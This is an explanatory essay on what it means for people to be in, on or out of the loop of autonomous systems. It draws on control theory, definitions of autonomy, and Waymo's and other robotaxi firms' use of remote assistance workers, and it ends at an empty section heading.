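# Humans in and out of the loop: why autonomous systems still depend on people

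## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Familiar examples are aircraft autopilots, airport trains, robot vacuum cleaners and driverless taxis. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps, are a newer one. Engineers describe a person's role in controlling such a system as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. These terms don't cover how long the system would keep working without people around it.

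Software drives the taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software reaches a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, a person in a distant operations centre, who sends back advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 of these agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or one for roughly every 43 cars in a fleet of 3,000 that gives more than 400,000 rides a week. The agents respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can use or discard their advice. Waymo also told Congress that its remote staff had never moved a car on US roads. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had not done so outside training.

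Other people have jobs less directly involved in driving. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) describes a contractor who worked at Waymo's parking depots in San Francisco. The account of one anonymous worker, given to an outlet openly hostile to Waymo, is weak evidence about conditions there, but it is enough to show that the depots have human staff. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American driverless-vehicle companies in February 2026, called the role of remote operators "important and little-understood".

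Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that "it is not autonomous driving" because "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes". Waymo, however, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles. Their disagreement seems to be about the word "autonomous" rather than about who does what, and whether the word applies depends on what one takes the loop to be.

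### The control loop and the silent person

A control loop is the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses the result. A thermostat runs one of the simplest. Suppose someone sets it to 20 °C and the sensor reads 18 °C. The controller subtracts the reading from the setting, gets an error of two degrees and switches the furnace on. The sensor keeps reading as the room warms, and the controller switches the furnace off when the error reaches zero. If someone opens a window on a cold day, the temperature drops, the error grows and the furnace comes back on. The controller doesn't need to detect the open window, because it responds only to the error.

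*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) describes the general form of this loop. The temperature setting is the reference input *r*, and the feedback *f* is the sensor reading after a filter has removed some of the noise. The controller receives the error *e* = *r* − *f* and sends commands to the plant, the traditional name for whatever it controls (here the furnace and the room). Disturbances such as the open window also act on the plant. The smaller the loop keeps *e* despite these disturbances, the better it works. A driverless car runs many such loops, which control lane position or the gap to the next car instead of temperature.

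The thermostat's cycle does not include a person. A thermostat could be built with a person in the cycle, and the possible arrangements can be distinguished by what the cycle does when that person gives no input.

A person is *in the loop* when a system waits for their approval before it acts. Suppose a thermostat detects a cold room, messages the owner, and lights the furnace only after the owner taps "yes". If the owner is asleep, the furnace stays off and the pipes can freeze. The owner is *on the loop* if the message instead says that the furnace will start in five minutes unless they cancel, and they watch the messages so they can stop it. With an ordinary thermostat the owner is *out of the loop*, because it sends no message and will heat an empty house for weeks with nobody watching. Writers on autonomous weapons make the same distinctions, based on whether a person must start the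 attack, may abort it, or has no part in it.

Some definitions instead depend on how often the person is involved. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) places a human in the loop when that human influences most or all of the system's decisions throughout its operation. A human on the loop supervises but usually need not intervene for the system to keep functioning, and a human out of the loop rarely or never supervises or intervenes. The two kinds of definition usually agree, but they differ when the system needs someone's approval only once a week and cannot continue without it. That person is almost out of the loop if we count interventions, but in the loop for that one decision if we consider what the system does when the person doesn't respond. The second answer seems more useful, because a missing weekly approval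 stops the system just as completely as a missing approval that is needed more often.

Being on the loop also requires the person to notice a problem and act before the cycle moves on. Five minutes is ample time to do this with a furnace. But when a program completes a trade in a thousandth of a second, the person watching it can only stop the next trade, even if they are officially responsible for oversight.

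Speed is also why Waymo's remote agents do not steer. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and a US operations centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. A car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second, so it would travel about 9 metres while a signal went to a US centre and back, or nearly 15 metres if the centre were abroad, before the agent had any time to think. That delay matters a great deal for avoiding a pedestrian, though hardly at all for answering a question. Between requests, the remote agents are out of the driving loop because they neither act in it nor watch it. The 2 mph manoeuvre would be an exception. If a stopped car moves only when a member of staff prompts it, that person is in the loop until the car has cleared the lane.

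### What engineers mean by "autonomous"

The obvious definition of an autonomous machine, one that runs without human intervention, is too broad. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) tests it on a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. Nobody intervenes while the program runs, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous, because the programmer settled every step in advance. Nothing that happens at run time, while the program is operating, affects its output.

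Johnson and Verdicchio contrast the prime-number printer with a program that trades shares for a user. It connects to a server, compares companies by criteria in its code and buys shares in the best one. If two companies tie, the designers could have the program message the user and buy shares in whichever company the user names. Or they could have it break the tie alone, by choosing the company that comes first in the alphabet, the older company, or one at random. Both versions differ from the printer because the purchase depends on data that arrive at run time, but in the version that sends a message, one of the run-time conditions is an act of the user. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that an artefact is autonomous when conditions in its environment determine its course of action at run time, without human intervention. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so the program that consults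 its user is less autonomous than the one that does not.

On a day without ties, the message-sending program would trade as usual even if its user could not be reached. Whether a person is in the loop therefore depends on the particular decision, and a machine can have a person in the loop for one decision in a thousand. Even when a program breaks ties alone, a person has decided how it does so, because the designer chose a general rule before anyone knew which companies would be involved. Taking a person out of the loop at run time often means that someone else makes the judgment earlier.

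Like tie-breaking rules, sensors can remove the need for a person to step in. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a device that waters a garden at fixed hours. Its owner has to switch it off after heavy rain and run it by hand in a drought. A device that measures soil moisture frees the owner from both chores, because it doesn't rely on the owner to check the weather.

Antsaklis, a control engineer, defines autonomy in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* by what a system achieves. His definition uses two sets, the goals *G* that the system should reach and the uncertainties *U* that it may face. The system is autonomous for that pair if it can reach every goal in *G* despite everything in *U*, and nobody outside it has to step in. The uncertainties are things about the system or its surroundings that the designers cannot know in advance. Calling a system "autonomous" is therefore incomplete without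 specifying *G* and *U*, just as calling it "optimal" is incomplete without specifying a measure. For example, cruise control is autonomous with respect to holding a steady speed under gusts of wind, a worn road surface and moderate hills. It is not autonomous if *U* includes a hill so steep that the driver has to step in. An airport train on its own rails and a car in city traffic may share the goal of getting passengers safely from one place to another, but the train's designers face a far smaller *U*. Automated trains of this kind were running in many airports well before anyone could hail a driverless taxi.

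Uncertainty plays roughly the same role in Antsaklis's definition as run time does in Johnson and Verdicchio's. Without uncertainty, he points out, engineers could program everything the system does in advance, as they can with the prime-number printer. The definitions differ on whether a system must achieve its goal to be autonomous. A trading program that reliably buys shares just before they collapse is still autonomous under Johnson and Verdicchio's definition, since nobody tells it what to buy. Under Antsaklis's, it is not autonomous with respect to the goal of making money, although it may well be with respect to the goal of buying shares every morning.

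Sataua reports that on November 5, 2026, three Waymo vehicles drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. If *U* includes freeway roadworks, those cars were not autonomous with respect to safe freeway travel in Antsaklis's sense, even though their driver's seats were empty. An empty seat shows that nobody in the car is driving, but not that the software can handle every situation on the road.

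Antsaklis gives a second definition, which he regards as equivalent and which fits robotaxis better. A system is autonomous with respect to *G* under a set of outside interventions *I* if it can achieve all of *G* with only those interventions. He writes the level of autonomy as *L* = *M*<sub>G</sub> / *M*<sub>I</sub>, where *M*<sub>G</sub> is a measure of the goals and *M*<sub>I</sub> a measure of the interventions, so a system that needs fewer interventions for the same goals is more autonomous. His example is again a thermostat. Residents turn a simple one down when they go out or go to bed. A smart one turns itself down, using occupancy sensors and a model of when people are comfortable, so *M*<sub>I</sub> falls while *M*<sub>G</sub> stays the same, and *L* rises.

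The formula works for ranking two machines with the same job, but it is less convincing as a measurement. It provides no common unit for comparing the goals of a taxi with those of a thermostat, and the quotient is undefined for a machine that needs no intervention, because *M*<sub>I</sub> is then zero. The formula also depends on the assumption that the interventions a system needs are inversely proportional to the uncertainty it can cope with, which Antsaklis stipulates without deriving.

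Waymo can reasonably use the word under the second definition, since a car that completes its trips with occasional advice is autonomous under that set of interventions. But ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, supports Reimer. Gipiškis and colleagues report that it reserves "autonomy" for a system that can modify its own intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A robotaxi does neither. The standard uses "automation" for what most engineers call autonomy. A system has "high automation" when it performs parts of its mission without external intervention, and "full automation" when it can perform all of it. Reimer called Waymo's cars "highly automated", which is close to the standard's term. The disagreement is largely about terminology, and settling it would not answer the interesting question of how much the cars depend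 on people.

### Other things people call a loop

The word "loop" also causes confusion because different fields use it differently. Control engineers use it to describe a system's structure, meaning which signals go where and whether the cycle can finish without a signal from a person. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators say that someone is "out of the loop" when that person has stopped following what the system is doing. Someone can be on the loop by design and still be out of it in this second sense. A safety driver who is reading messages on a phone, for example, has a working brake pedal but isn't aware enough of what the car is doing to know when to use it.

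In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to people who help to build a model, for instance by labelling pictures or choosing the examples from which it would learn most. The loop is the training process, in which people label data, engineers train the model and look at its errors, and people then label more data. None of this has to happen while the model is in use, so a model can learn from a million hand-labelled street scenes and afterwards steer a car with nobody in its control loop.

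A company that promises to keep humans in the loop may therefore mean that a person approves each action before it happens, or that people labelled the training data before the system was put into use. A customer who expects the first could end up buying a system that acts without anyone's approval.

### Loops around the control loop

Control loops can sit inside one another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a satellite whose inner loop turns the solar panels to whatever angle yields the most current. When the satellite passes into the Earth's shadow, no angle yields any current, so the inner loop's task becomes impossible. An outer loop, which receives information about the coming shadow, makes the controller lock the panels in place until the satellite comes out. The outer loop changes the inner loop's goal but leaves the inner loop to run the motor. A resident who turns the thermostat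 down at bedtime also closes an outer loop, slowly and by hand.

The people around an autonomous machine are related to it in much the same way. Each slower loop changes something that stays fixed in the faster loops. The durations in the table are orders of magnitude, and particular cases will differ (an engineer can sometimes undo a bad software release in minutes).

| Loop | Time for one turn | What a turn can change | Example from a driverless taxi service |
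|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Milliseconds to seconds | Speed and direction | The software detects a traffic cone and brakes |
| Help with exceptions | Seconds to minutes | How the car handles one situation | A remote agent advises on a blocked lane |
| Repair | Hours to days | The condition of hardware and software | A technician replaces a damaged sensor |
| Retraining | Days to months | The model itself | Engineers add scenes of roadworks to the training data |
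| Redesign | Months to years | Sensors, goals and operating limits | The company extends the service to freeways |

A person can leave the control loop and remain in all the others. This is roughly what happened to the taxi driver's job. The driver used to steer, judge unusual situations, notice strange noises from the brakes and learn new one-way systems. Software now does the steering, and remote agents, depot staff and engineers do much of the rest, at different speeds and mostly out of the passenger's sight.

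Waymo's trouble on freeways is an example of the slow loops. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving there autonomously. According to Sataua, the state imposed a restriction in May 2026 because of incidents like those that would happen that November. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, took corrective action and gradually restored the rides from late July. The incident with the three cars in the November closure followed, as did a separate one in which a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere.

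The cars' control loops could respond to a cone in a fraction of a second throughout, but the behaviour they produced around roadworks needed correcting. People spent more than two months trying to correct it and, in the department's judgment, did not succeed. The regulator is also part of the outermost loop, because its decision changed where the cars may drive. Meanwhile, some people have moved back to an inner loop, as Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

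We can also ask what happens in the slow loops when a person stops responding or working, but the effects take longer to appear. A car waiting for advice that doesn't come has a visible problem within minutes, while a fleet whose technicians stopped work would probably look healthy for the rest of the day. A machine can therefore be free of human instruction at run time and still lack self-sufficiency, the ability to keep functioning without outside support.

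The *functional system* is everything, including people, that must keep contributing for a function to continue at the required standard. Johnson and Verdicchio use a similar but wider definition of an AI system, which covers the computational artefact together with the people and behaviour that make it useful. In the case of a heated building, they include even the people who made and installed the thermostat, whose work ended before the heating was first used.

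## Two meanings of autonomy and the boundary of the working system

A driverless taxi can choose its own route and speed and still depend on a depot every night. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) explains such cases by separating two everyday senses of "autonomy". The first is self-sufficiency, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. The second is self-directedness, as when an "autonomous region" runs its own affairs without outside control.

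A machine can need close human direction but no physical maintenance, or the reverse. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers managed their actions in detail because a mistake could have ended the mission. Yet no technician could go to Mars to repair them, so each rover had to survive its whole working life without anyone touching it. A driverless taxi has the opposite combination, since nobody steers it but technicians can and do service it in the evenings.

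Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two abilities against each other. A machine with little of either is a burden on its operators. Operators who hold back a capable machine, as NASA did, rely on it too little, and those who give a machine more freedom than it can handle trust it too much. Even a machine with plenty of both can cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. David Woods, a co-author, calls this "strong silent automation".

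In that diagram, "self-sufficiency" mostly means competence at the task, which is narrower than taking care of oneself. A chess program may beat every human player and still depend on people to keep its power on.

### Acting alone and keeping oneself going

Researchers in artificial life, who build robots, simulations and chemical models to study living things, separate competence from self-maintenance more sharply. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, sort the field's definitions into two families. *Behavioural autonomy* is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, even if a designer decided what the machine is and what it is for. *Constitutive autonomy* belongs to a system that produces and maintains itself. The idea comes from biologists of the 1970s who described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. In such a system, a network of processes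 makes components that keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings. A living cell's chemistry, for example, builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together.

No ordinary robot comes close to maintaining itself through its own activity, as a cell does. A delivery robot doesn't rebuild its motors by delivering parcels, and it would be the same object if it stayed in a cupboard, whereas a cell that stops working soon ceases to be a cell.

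Froese and colleagues criticise both the behavioural and the constitutive definitions of autonomy. Almost any robot meets the behavioural requirements, and some writers have even called a remotely controlled Mars explorer autonomous. The constitutive requirements are precise but exclude nearly everything except organisms. Froese and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate dimensions. Researchers disagree about whether constitutive autonomy has degrees. Francisco Varela, a founder of the autopoietic tradition, held that a system either produces itself or doesn't. The philosopher Mark Bickhard allows degrees, according to how actively a system contributes to its own persistence. Bickhard's version is more useful for machines. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger before the battery runs flat contributes a little to its own persistence but depends on its owner for the rest.

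In *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, an opinion piece that was not peer reviewed, Lodwich (2016) draws a related contrast between products and organisms. In the industrial model, an autonomous product saves its operator effort but stays under the operator's control. In the systemic model, a system is autonomous to the extent that it preserves its structure against its environment. By this definition, even a rock has some autonomy, and a highly autonomous product would resist its owner.

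Lodwich also gives the example of a vacuum cleaner, which wears out if left to itself. But people find vacuum cleaners useful and keep making new ones, so if we count the machines and their users as one system, that system sustains itself. Whether something is self-sufficient therefore depends on what we include in it.

### Where the working system ends

Johnson and Verdicchio count the *computational artefact* (the program and the hardware it runs on), the people around it, and institutional arrangements as parts of an AI system. They include institutional arrangements because these give the artefact's output a meaning. For example, a program for a new kind of money may run perfectly and still have no use until networks of people accept its records as money.

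Johnson and Verdicchio accuse many writers on AI of "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking the people and decisions that make AI systems what they are. In response to a story about a chess-playing robot that kills a person who tries to unplug it, they argue that someone would first have had to build the robot with sensors and limbs fit for killing, and with software to control them. Their confidence that a machine stays within what its programmers specified suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than today's AI agents, which can write and run new code. But their accusation doesn't depend on that confidence, because even an agent that surprises its makers runs on computers that people bought, connected and agreed to leave switched on.

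The developers of driverless cars are only partly blind in this way. For *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021), researchers interviewed just over 50 people anonymously between 2019 and 2021, for an average of about an hour each. Sixteen worked in research and development at driverless-vehicle technology companies, eleven were academic technologists and six came from carmakers. The rest included other academics and policymakers. The interviewers first asked what people expected of the technology, then about its relationships with users, other road users, infrastructure and government. Tennant and Stilgoe call these relationships *attachments*, a term they take from the sociologist Bruno Latour.

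They found attachments in three layers:

- **In the car.** Developers depended on sensors, batteries, maintenance, detailed maps and, in most test vehicles, a safety driver. One former employee of a driverless-car company described a windstorm that tilts a traffic light, so that the light no longer matches the map and the car stops dead. Another interviewee said that a vehicle doesn't learn at all. It records data, and the learning takes place in central software that serves the whole fleet.
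- **On the road.** Software that has learned from white lines can fail where the lines have worn away. Cars also have to deal with pedestrians and cyclists, whom some developers called "dynamic objects".
- **In the wider world.** The companies needed investors, favourable regulators, public acceptance and a good deal of hidden labour. One mapping specialist mentioned a team of 100 people in India who labelled laser-scanner data.

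Developers disagreed about how to deal with these attachments. Some favoured "brute force", expecting that enough data and computing would overcome them. One interviewee said that relying on a detailed map of the lanes felt like cheating. Others wanted to "solve the world one place at a time", and accepted that their cars would work only where the company had prepared for them. One start-up's chief executive chose freeways as a simpler setting, but investors took the choice as a sign that the company's engineers were weak. A third group hoped to "reduce the complexity of the space" by changing the surroundings, with separate bicycle lanes, traffic lights that transmit their colour by radio, or pedestrians who cross only at marked crossings. One interviewee pointed out that engineers have long built vehicles for settings this tightly constrained, namely monorails.

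In Antsaklis's terms, the brute-force strategy is to try to enlarge the set of uncertainties *U* that the car can handle. The other approaches reduce the uncertainties it meets, either by choosing where it operates or by altering that environment.

The interviews date from a period when the industry was retreating from its early promises and Waymo's driverless service covered about 50 square miles around Chandler, Arizona. Waymo has since expanded a long way by working one place at a time. The study is good evidence of how developers think about dependence, but weak evidence of how much dependence there is. White paint, venture capital and a safety driver all count as attachments, but a test car might drive normally for months after losing its investors, while it might need its safety driver within the hour.

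Tennant and Stilgoe also report an argument by David Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT, that helps explain why people overlook the human part. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), Mindell attacks what he calls the "myth of replacement". He argues that machines displace people rather than replace them, as when a submersible's crew moves to a control booth. What looks like full autonomy is often "human action removed in time". For example, the designer of a trading program decides how it will break ties, perhaps years before a tie occurs.

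Mindell's argument is useful for finding the people involved in a system, but it applies to every program. For example, someone wrote the program that prints the first hundred prime numbers, but it will work just as well after that person retires. We still need to know which people the machine could now run without.

### The withdrawal test

One way to find out is to ask how long a machine would keep doing its job if a particular person stopped contributing. This reference calls the question the *withdrawal test*. The test is its own device rather than an established engineering procedure, and has five steps:

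1. Name the function.
2. Set the standard that the function has to meet.
3. State the conditions, including the disturbances that the system should cope with.
4. Withdraw one human contribution and leave everything else in place.
5. Measure how long the function continues to meet the standard.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to keep the floors clean in a flat where two adults and a cat live. The standard is that no dirt is visible in the evening on any floor it can reach. The machine has electricity, a charger and a daily schedule, and it collects 60 millilitres of dust and hair a day in a 300-millilitre bin. If the owners stop emptying the bin, it fills in five days, and on the sixth the floors no longer meet the standard. If they buy a dock that sucks the dust into a three-litre bag, the bag takes about 50 days to fill, so the machine still needs a person, but only a tenth as often.

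Other contributions give very different results. The times below are plausible guesses for this imaginary flat, not measurements.

| Contribution withdrawn | What goes wrong | Time until the floors fail |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up socks and cables | The machine jams or misses part of the floor | Hours to a day |
| Emptying the bin | The machine can't hold more dust | Five days |
| Cutting hair off the brush | The brush picks up less and less | Weeks |
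| Replacing the battery | The machine stops before it has finished | Years |

The owners' most urgent job is tidying the floor, which few people would think of as operating a vacuum cleaner. It is more urgent than looking after the battery, even though the machine can't run without one.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) nevertheless uses the Roomba, a popular robot vacuum cleaner, as its example of self-sufficiency, because it can vacuum a room without assistance. The Roomba is self-sufficient for a single pass over a tidy room, but not for keeping a flat clean all year. The paper itself makes the general point that autonomy depends on the task. Its example is the cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by the Pentagon's research agency, which were fully autonomous at completing a set course but might have been far from autonomous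 at fetching groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if someone defines its task narrowly enough, so anyone who reports the result of a withdrawal test has to report the function too.

Under this test, who counts as part of the functional system also depends on the period considered. The person who replaces the battery is needed to keep the flat clean for a decade, but not for this month. The engineer who designed the brush isn't needed for either, unless the manufacturer has to change the design.

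Withdrawing a human contribution to see whether a system depends on it can give misleading results. If either resident will empty the bin, withdrawing one of them changes nothing, but withdrawing both stops the machine within a week. Contributions that can replace each other therefore have to be withdrawn together. The results also depend on the conditions, because a car with worn brakes may complete a hundred gentle trips and then fail at its first emergency stop. Nobody could responsibly withdraw the mechanics from a working taxi fleet as a test, so evidence about such systems has to come from strikes, outages and staff shortages. This evidence is messy because several things usually change at once.

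Researchers who study software failures are also interested in the people around a machine. Richard Cook studied how experts keep large computer systems running, and the summary of one of his talks recommends examining experts' cognitive work to understand "the system" itself. Cook and Woods both worked on the Stella Report. According to a talk published by IT Revolution, the year-long project closely examined one incident each at IBM, Etsy and the stock exchange operator IEX. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *human cognitive work happens above the line* (2019) describes the report's picture of an organisation, in which people's thinking is above a dividing line. The withdrawal test focuses more narrowly on how long the function lasts when some of that human work stops.

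### Dependence on farmers and doctors

If any dependence on others disqualified a machine from being autonomous, it would disqualify every human being too, and the word would be useless. A surgeon depends on farmers for food and may one day need another surgeon, but nobody concludes that surgeons lack autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues give the similar case of a Navy SEAL, whom most people would consider highly autonomous but who relies on a team, as the team relies on the wider Navy. They also quote a US Defense Science Board task force, which wrote in 2012 that there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

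This objection refutes the argument that a taxi doesn't really drive itself because a depot cleans it. We can still compare kinds of dependence by how specific the support is, how often it is needed and how easily someone else could provide it.

A driverless taxi depends on its remote assistants more tightly than the surgeon depends on farmers. The farmer grows wheat without knowing that the surgeon exists, while a remote assistant has to know one company's cars and software. The surgeon can buy bread made from another farmer's wheat, or live on tinned food for weeks. A stuck taxi may need help within minutes and can't get it from a rival company, although a shared market in remote assistance could narrow the gap.

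The surgeon and the taxi also differ in who arranges their support. The surgeon notices hunger, chooses a shop and buys food. The taxi can send its own request for advice, but people decide how many staff are needed to answer and hire them. On Bickhard's view, a machine that ordered and paid for its own repairs would have more constitutive autonomy than one that waited for its owner to notice a fault.

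Some people depend on others as tightly as any machine does. A patient on a ventilator needs constant, specialised support that is hard to replace, but may still make every important decision about their own life. The comparison with farmers is therefore evidence about self-sufficiency, not self-directedness. We can't use evidence about depots and helpers to determine how freely a machine chooses its actions, or infer from an empty driver's seat how long it would last alone.

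Engineers might answer that they never claimed otherwise, and their narrow definition has the merit of being easy to apply. An observer can watch the machine at work and see whether anyone steps in. A mechanic who services it at night doesn't make it less autonomous in this sense. Antsaklis's second definition even requires engineers to state which outside interventions they allow. Buyers usually want something similar, a machine that saves them work and continues to obey them, and few would pay extra for one that could survive without them.

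But other engineers have used the word less carefully. Froese and colleagues note that people in engineering and robotics often use "autonomy" to mean a machine's self-sufficiency at a task. Of two roboticists, Rodney Brooks used the word for robots that carried all their energy and computing on board, and Rolf Pfeifer required autonomous agents to function without human "intervention, supervision, or instruction". Companies went much further in their publicity. Tennant and Stilgoe quote Waymo's ultimate goal of technology that could take someone from A to B "anytime, anywhere and in all conditions", and Elon Musk's prediction in 2015 of "complete autonomy in approximately 2 years". Such claims gave customers some reason to imagine a car that didn't depend on people at all.

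### Human cognition in all AI

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025) argues that all AI involves human cognition, "no matter what", because she defines AI as any relationship between people and technology in which a machine or algorithm appears to take over some part of human cognitive labour, however small. An alarm clock fits this definition because it took over from the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake others for work. One knocker-upper, Mary Smith, woke London dockworkers with a peashooter in 1931.

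Guest then classifies each relationship by what it does to people. *Enhancement* improves or adds to their abilities, as an abacus can improve mental arithmetic. *Replacement* does a job for them and leaves their abilities mostly unchanged. *Displacement* erodes their skills and hides the labour of others. The same device can belong to different categories for different users. A calculator does little harm to an adult who already knows arithmetic, but a child who relies on one may never learn to add.

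This adds something the withdrawal test would miss. The floors of the flat are equally clean whether or not the owners have forgotten how to sweep, and measuring how long the machine lasts doesn't show whether the people who maintain it are well paid. Guest is more sweeping about current systems, classing language models, image generators and chatbots, in the uses she considers, as harmful displacement. This leaves little room for a user who learns something from one.

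Guest's general claim that all AI involves human cognition also can't measure how much a system depends on people, because it would be equally true of an alarm clock and a chatbot. Her own tables distinguish between them. Under "human-in-the-loop" she enters "none" for the alarm clock and the calculator, though she allows that somebody may have to change a calculator's batteries. For the chatbot she enters data, programmers and "sweatshop workers".

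She adds that such workers may be refining a chatbot's output in real time or may have done so in the recent past. A user could not tell which. If the workers stopped, the answers would immediately get worse only in the first case, because a chatbot refined earlier would keep answering much as before.

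## Remote help when a driverless car is unsure

Companies differ in how they describe the people who remotely advise their driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries in the United States, compares them to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo calls them "remote assistance agents", and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, calls them "TeleGuidance tacticians". Their jobs are similar enough to call them all helpers.

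### One request from start to finish

A driverless taxi might come up behind a delivery lorry that has stopped in its lane. The taxi should wait if the lorry is queuing and go round if it is unloading. The taxi's software might estimate a 70% chance that the lorry is unloading, when its designers require 95% before the taxi may cross into the next lane (both figures are invented). A program can detect this kind of uncertainty by comparing the estimate with the required figure.

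Motional told Senator Markey that when one of its cars is unsure how to proceed, it stops safely and sends a helper in Las Vegas details of the situation and a plan for getting past it. The helper, who can see through the car's outside cameras, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach a clear outer lane. The car then checks the scene again and makes the manoeuvre only if it still seems safe. If the helper can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send someone to it.

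Waymo's cars request help more readily, sometimes even when they could confidently continue alone. Software sends each request to an available helper certified for that kind of question, which can be as simple as whether the cabin is clean. Helpers answer within seconds on average, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. Waymo claims in its letter to Markey that the cars resolve "a vast majority" of their requests before a helper answers. A car can also delay following the advice. In one Waymo video, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride across it.

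If an unsure driverless car waits for a person to confirm that it may go, that person is in the loop for that decision, even if they always say yes. Nobody is in the loop if the car resolves the uncertainty itself.

The companies' main reassurance about bad advice from a remote helper is that the car can refuse it, but the car can do so only if it detects the error. It usually will when a cyclist is in the way, but it may not when the error concerns the question it needed help with. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on wrong information from a helper and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that the car's own check doesn't always catch a helper's mistake.

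### Assistance, driving and the word "autonomous"

Companies take much of their vocabulary from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. It defines the *dynamic driving task* as what a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. In *remote driving*, a distant person performs some or all of this task in real time. In *remote assistance*, a distant person gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it can't manage, but the vehicle still does all the driving.

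Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, lets its remote helpers advise a car, nudge it a short way forwards or backwards, or reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and then drive at no more than 10 mph. Tesla says that remote driving saves waiting for someone to come and move a badly placed car. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all say that their helpers do not drive.

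J3016 also defines the *fallback*, which is the response when something breaks or the vehicle leaves its operating limits. Either a person takes over the driving, or the vehicle reaches a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. The standard grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Level 4 differs from level 3 in that the system performs the fallback itself, instead of relying on a person who must be ready to take over when it signals.

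A car's level of automation may depend on what it does while it waits for help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live traffic lane when a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label. Smith has spent four years pushing for J3016 to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

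Aurora says that if no helper responds, its lorry will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. Under the withdrawal test, the lorry might stay safe without helpers as long as it had somewhere to pull over. But if its function is to deliver freight, it fails at the first problem it can't solve alone. When a company says its vehicles don't need helpers and a critic disagrees, they may have different functions in mind.

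J3016 advises against calling driving systems "autonomous" because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication or cooperation with anyone outside it. According to the standard, a system could be called autonomous if it performs all its functions independently and self-sufficiently, but one that relies on outsiders is better called cooperative. Waymo cites J3016 to show that its helpers are not remote drivers. The standard supports that claim, but gives much less support to Waymo's use of the phrase "fully autonomous".

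### What Waymo told the Senate

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4, 2026, the day after Markey sent his questions to the seven companies. He told the senators that some of the company's helpers were in the Philippines, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026).

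Waymo gave written answers on February 17. It has about 70 helpers on duty for its 3,000 cars, working from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half of the workforce is in the Philippines. Waymo reserves the most complex work for its Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States and deals with collisions, the police and towing.

Markey's office objected that half of these helpers need only a Philippine driving licence, so they may never have passed an American test. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules, requires good English and recertifies everyone every six months. The school bus case gives the objection some support, since American tests cover when to stop for a school bus. But the office did not establish where that helper worked or which licence they held.

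The office's objection about delay is weaker, because delay hardly matters when staff are only answering a car's request for help. The office points out that messages take two-thirds longer to travel between a car and the Philippines than between a car and an American centre. Waymo answers that network routing matters more than distance, since its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but concedes that nobody has identified the equivalent limit for remote assistance.

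None of the seven companies would publish how often its vehicles request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests is not very informative about the cars because so many requests need no answer. That seems a good reason to also publish the number of answers the cars used, rather than withhold both. Without either figure, outsiders have to estimate the cars' reliance on remote help from staffing levels.

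### How many helpers a fleet needs

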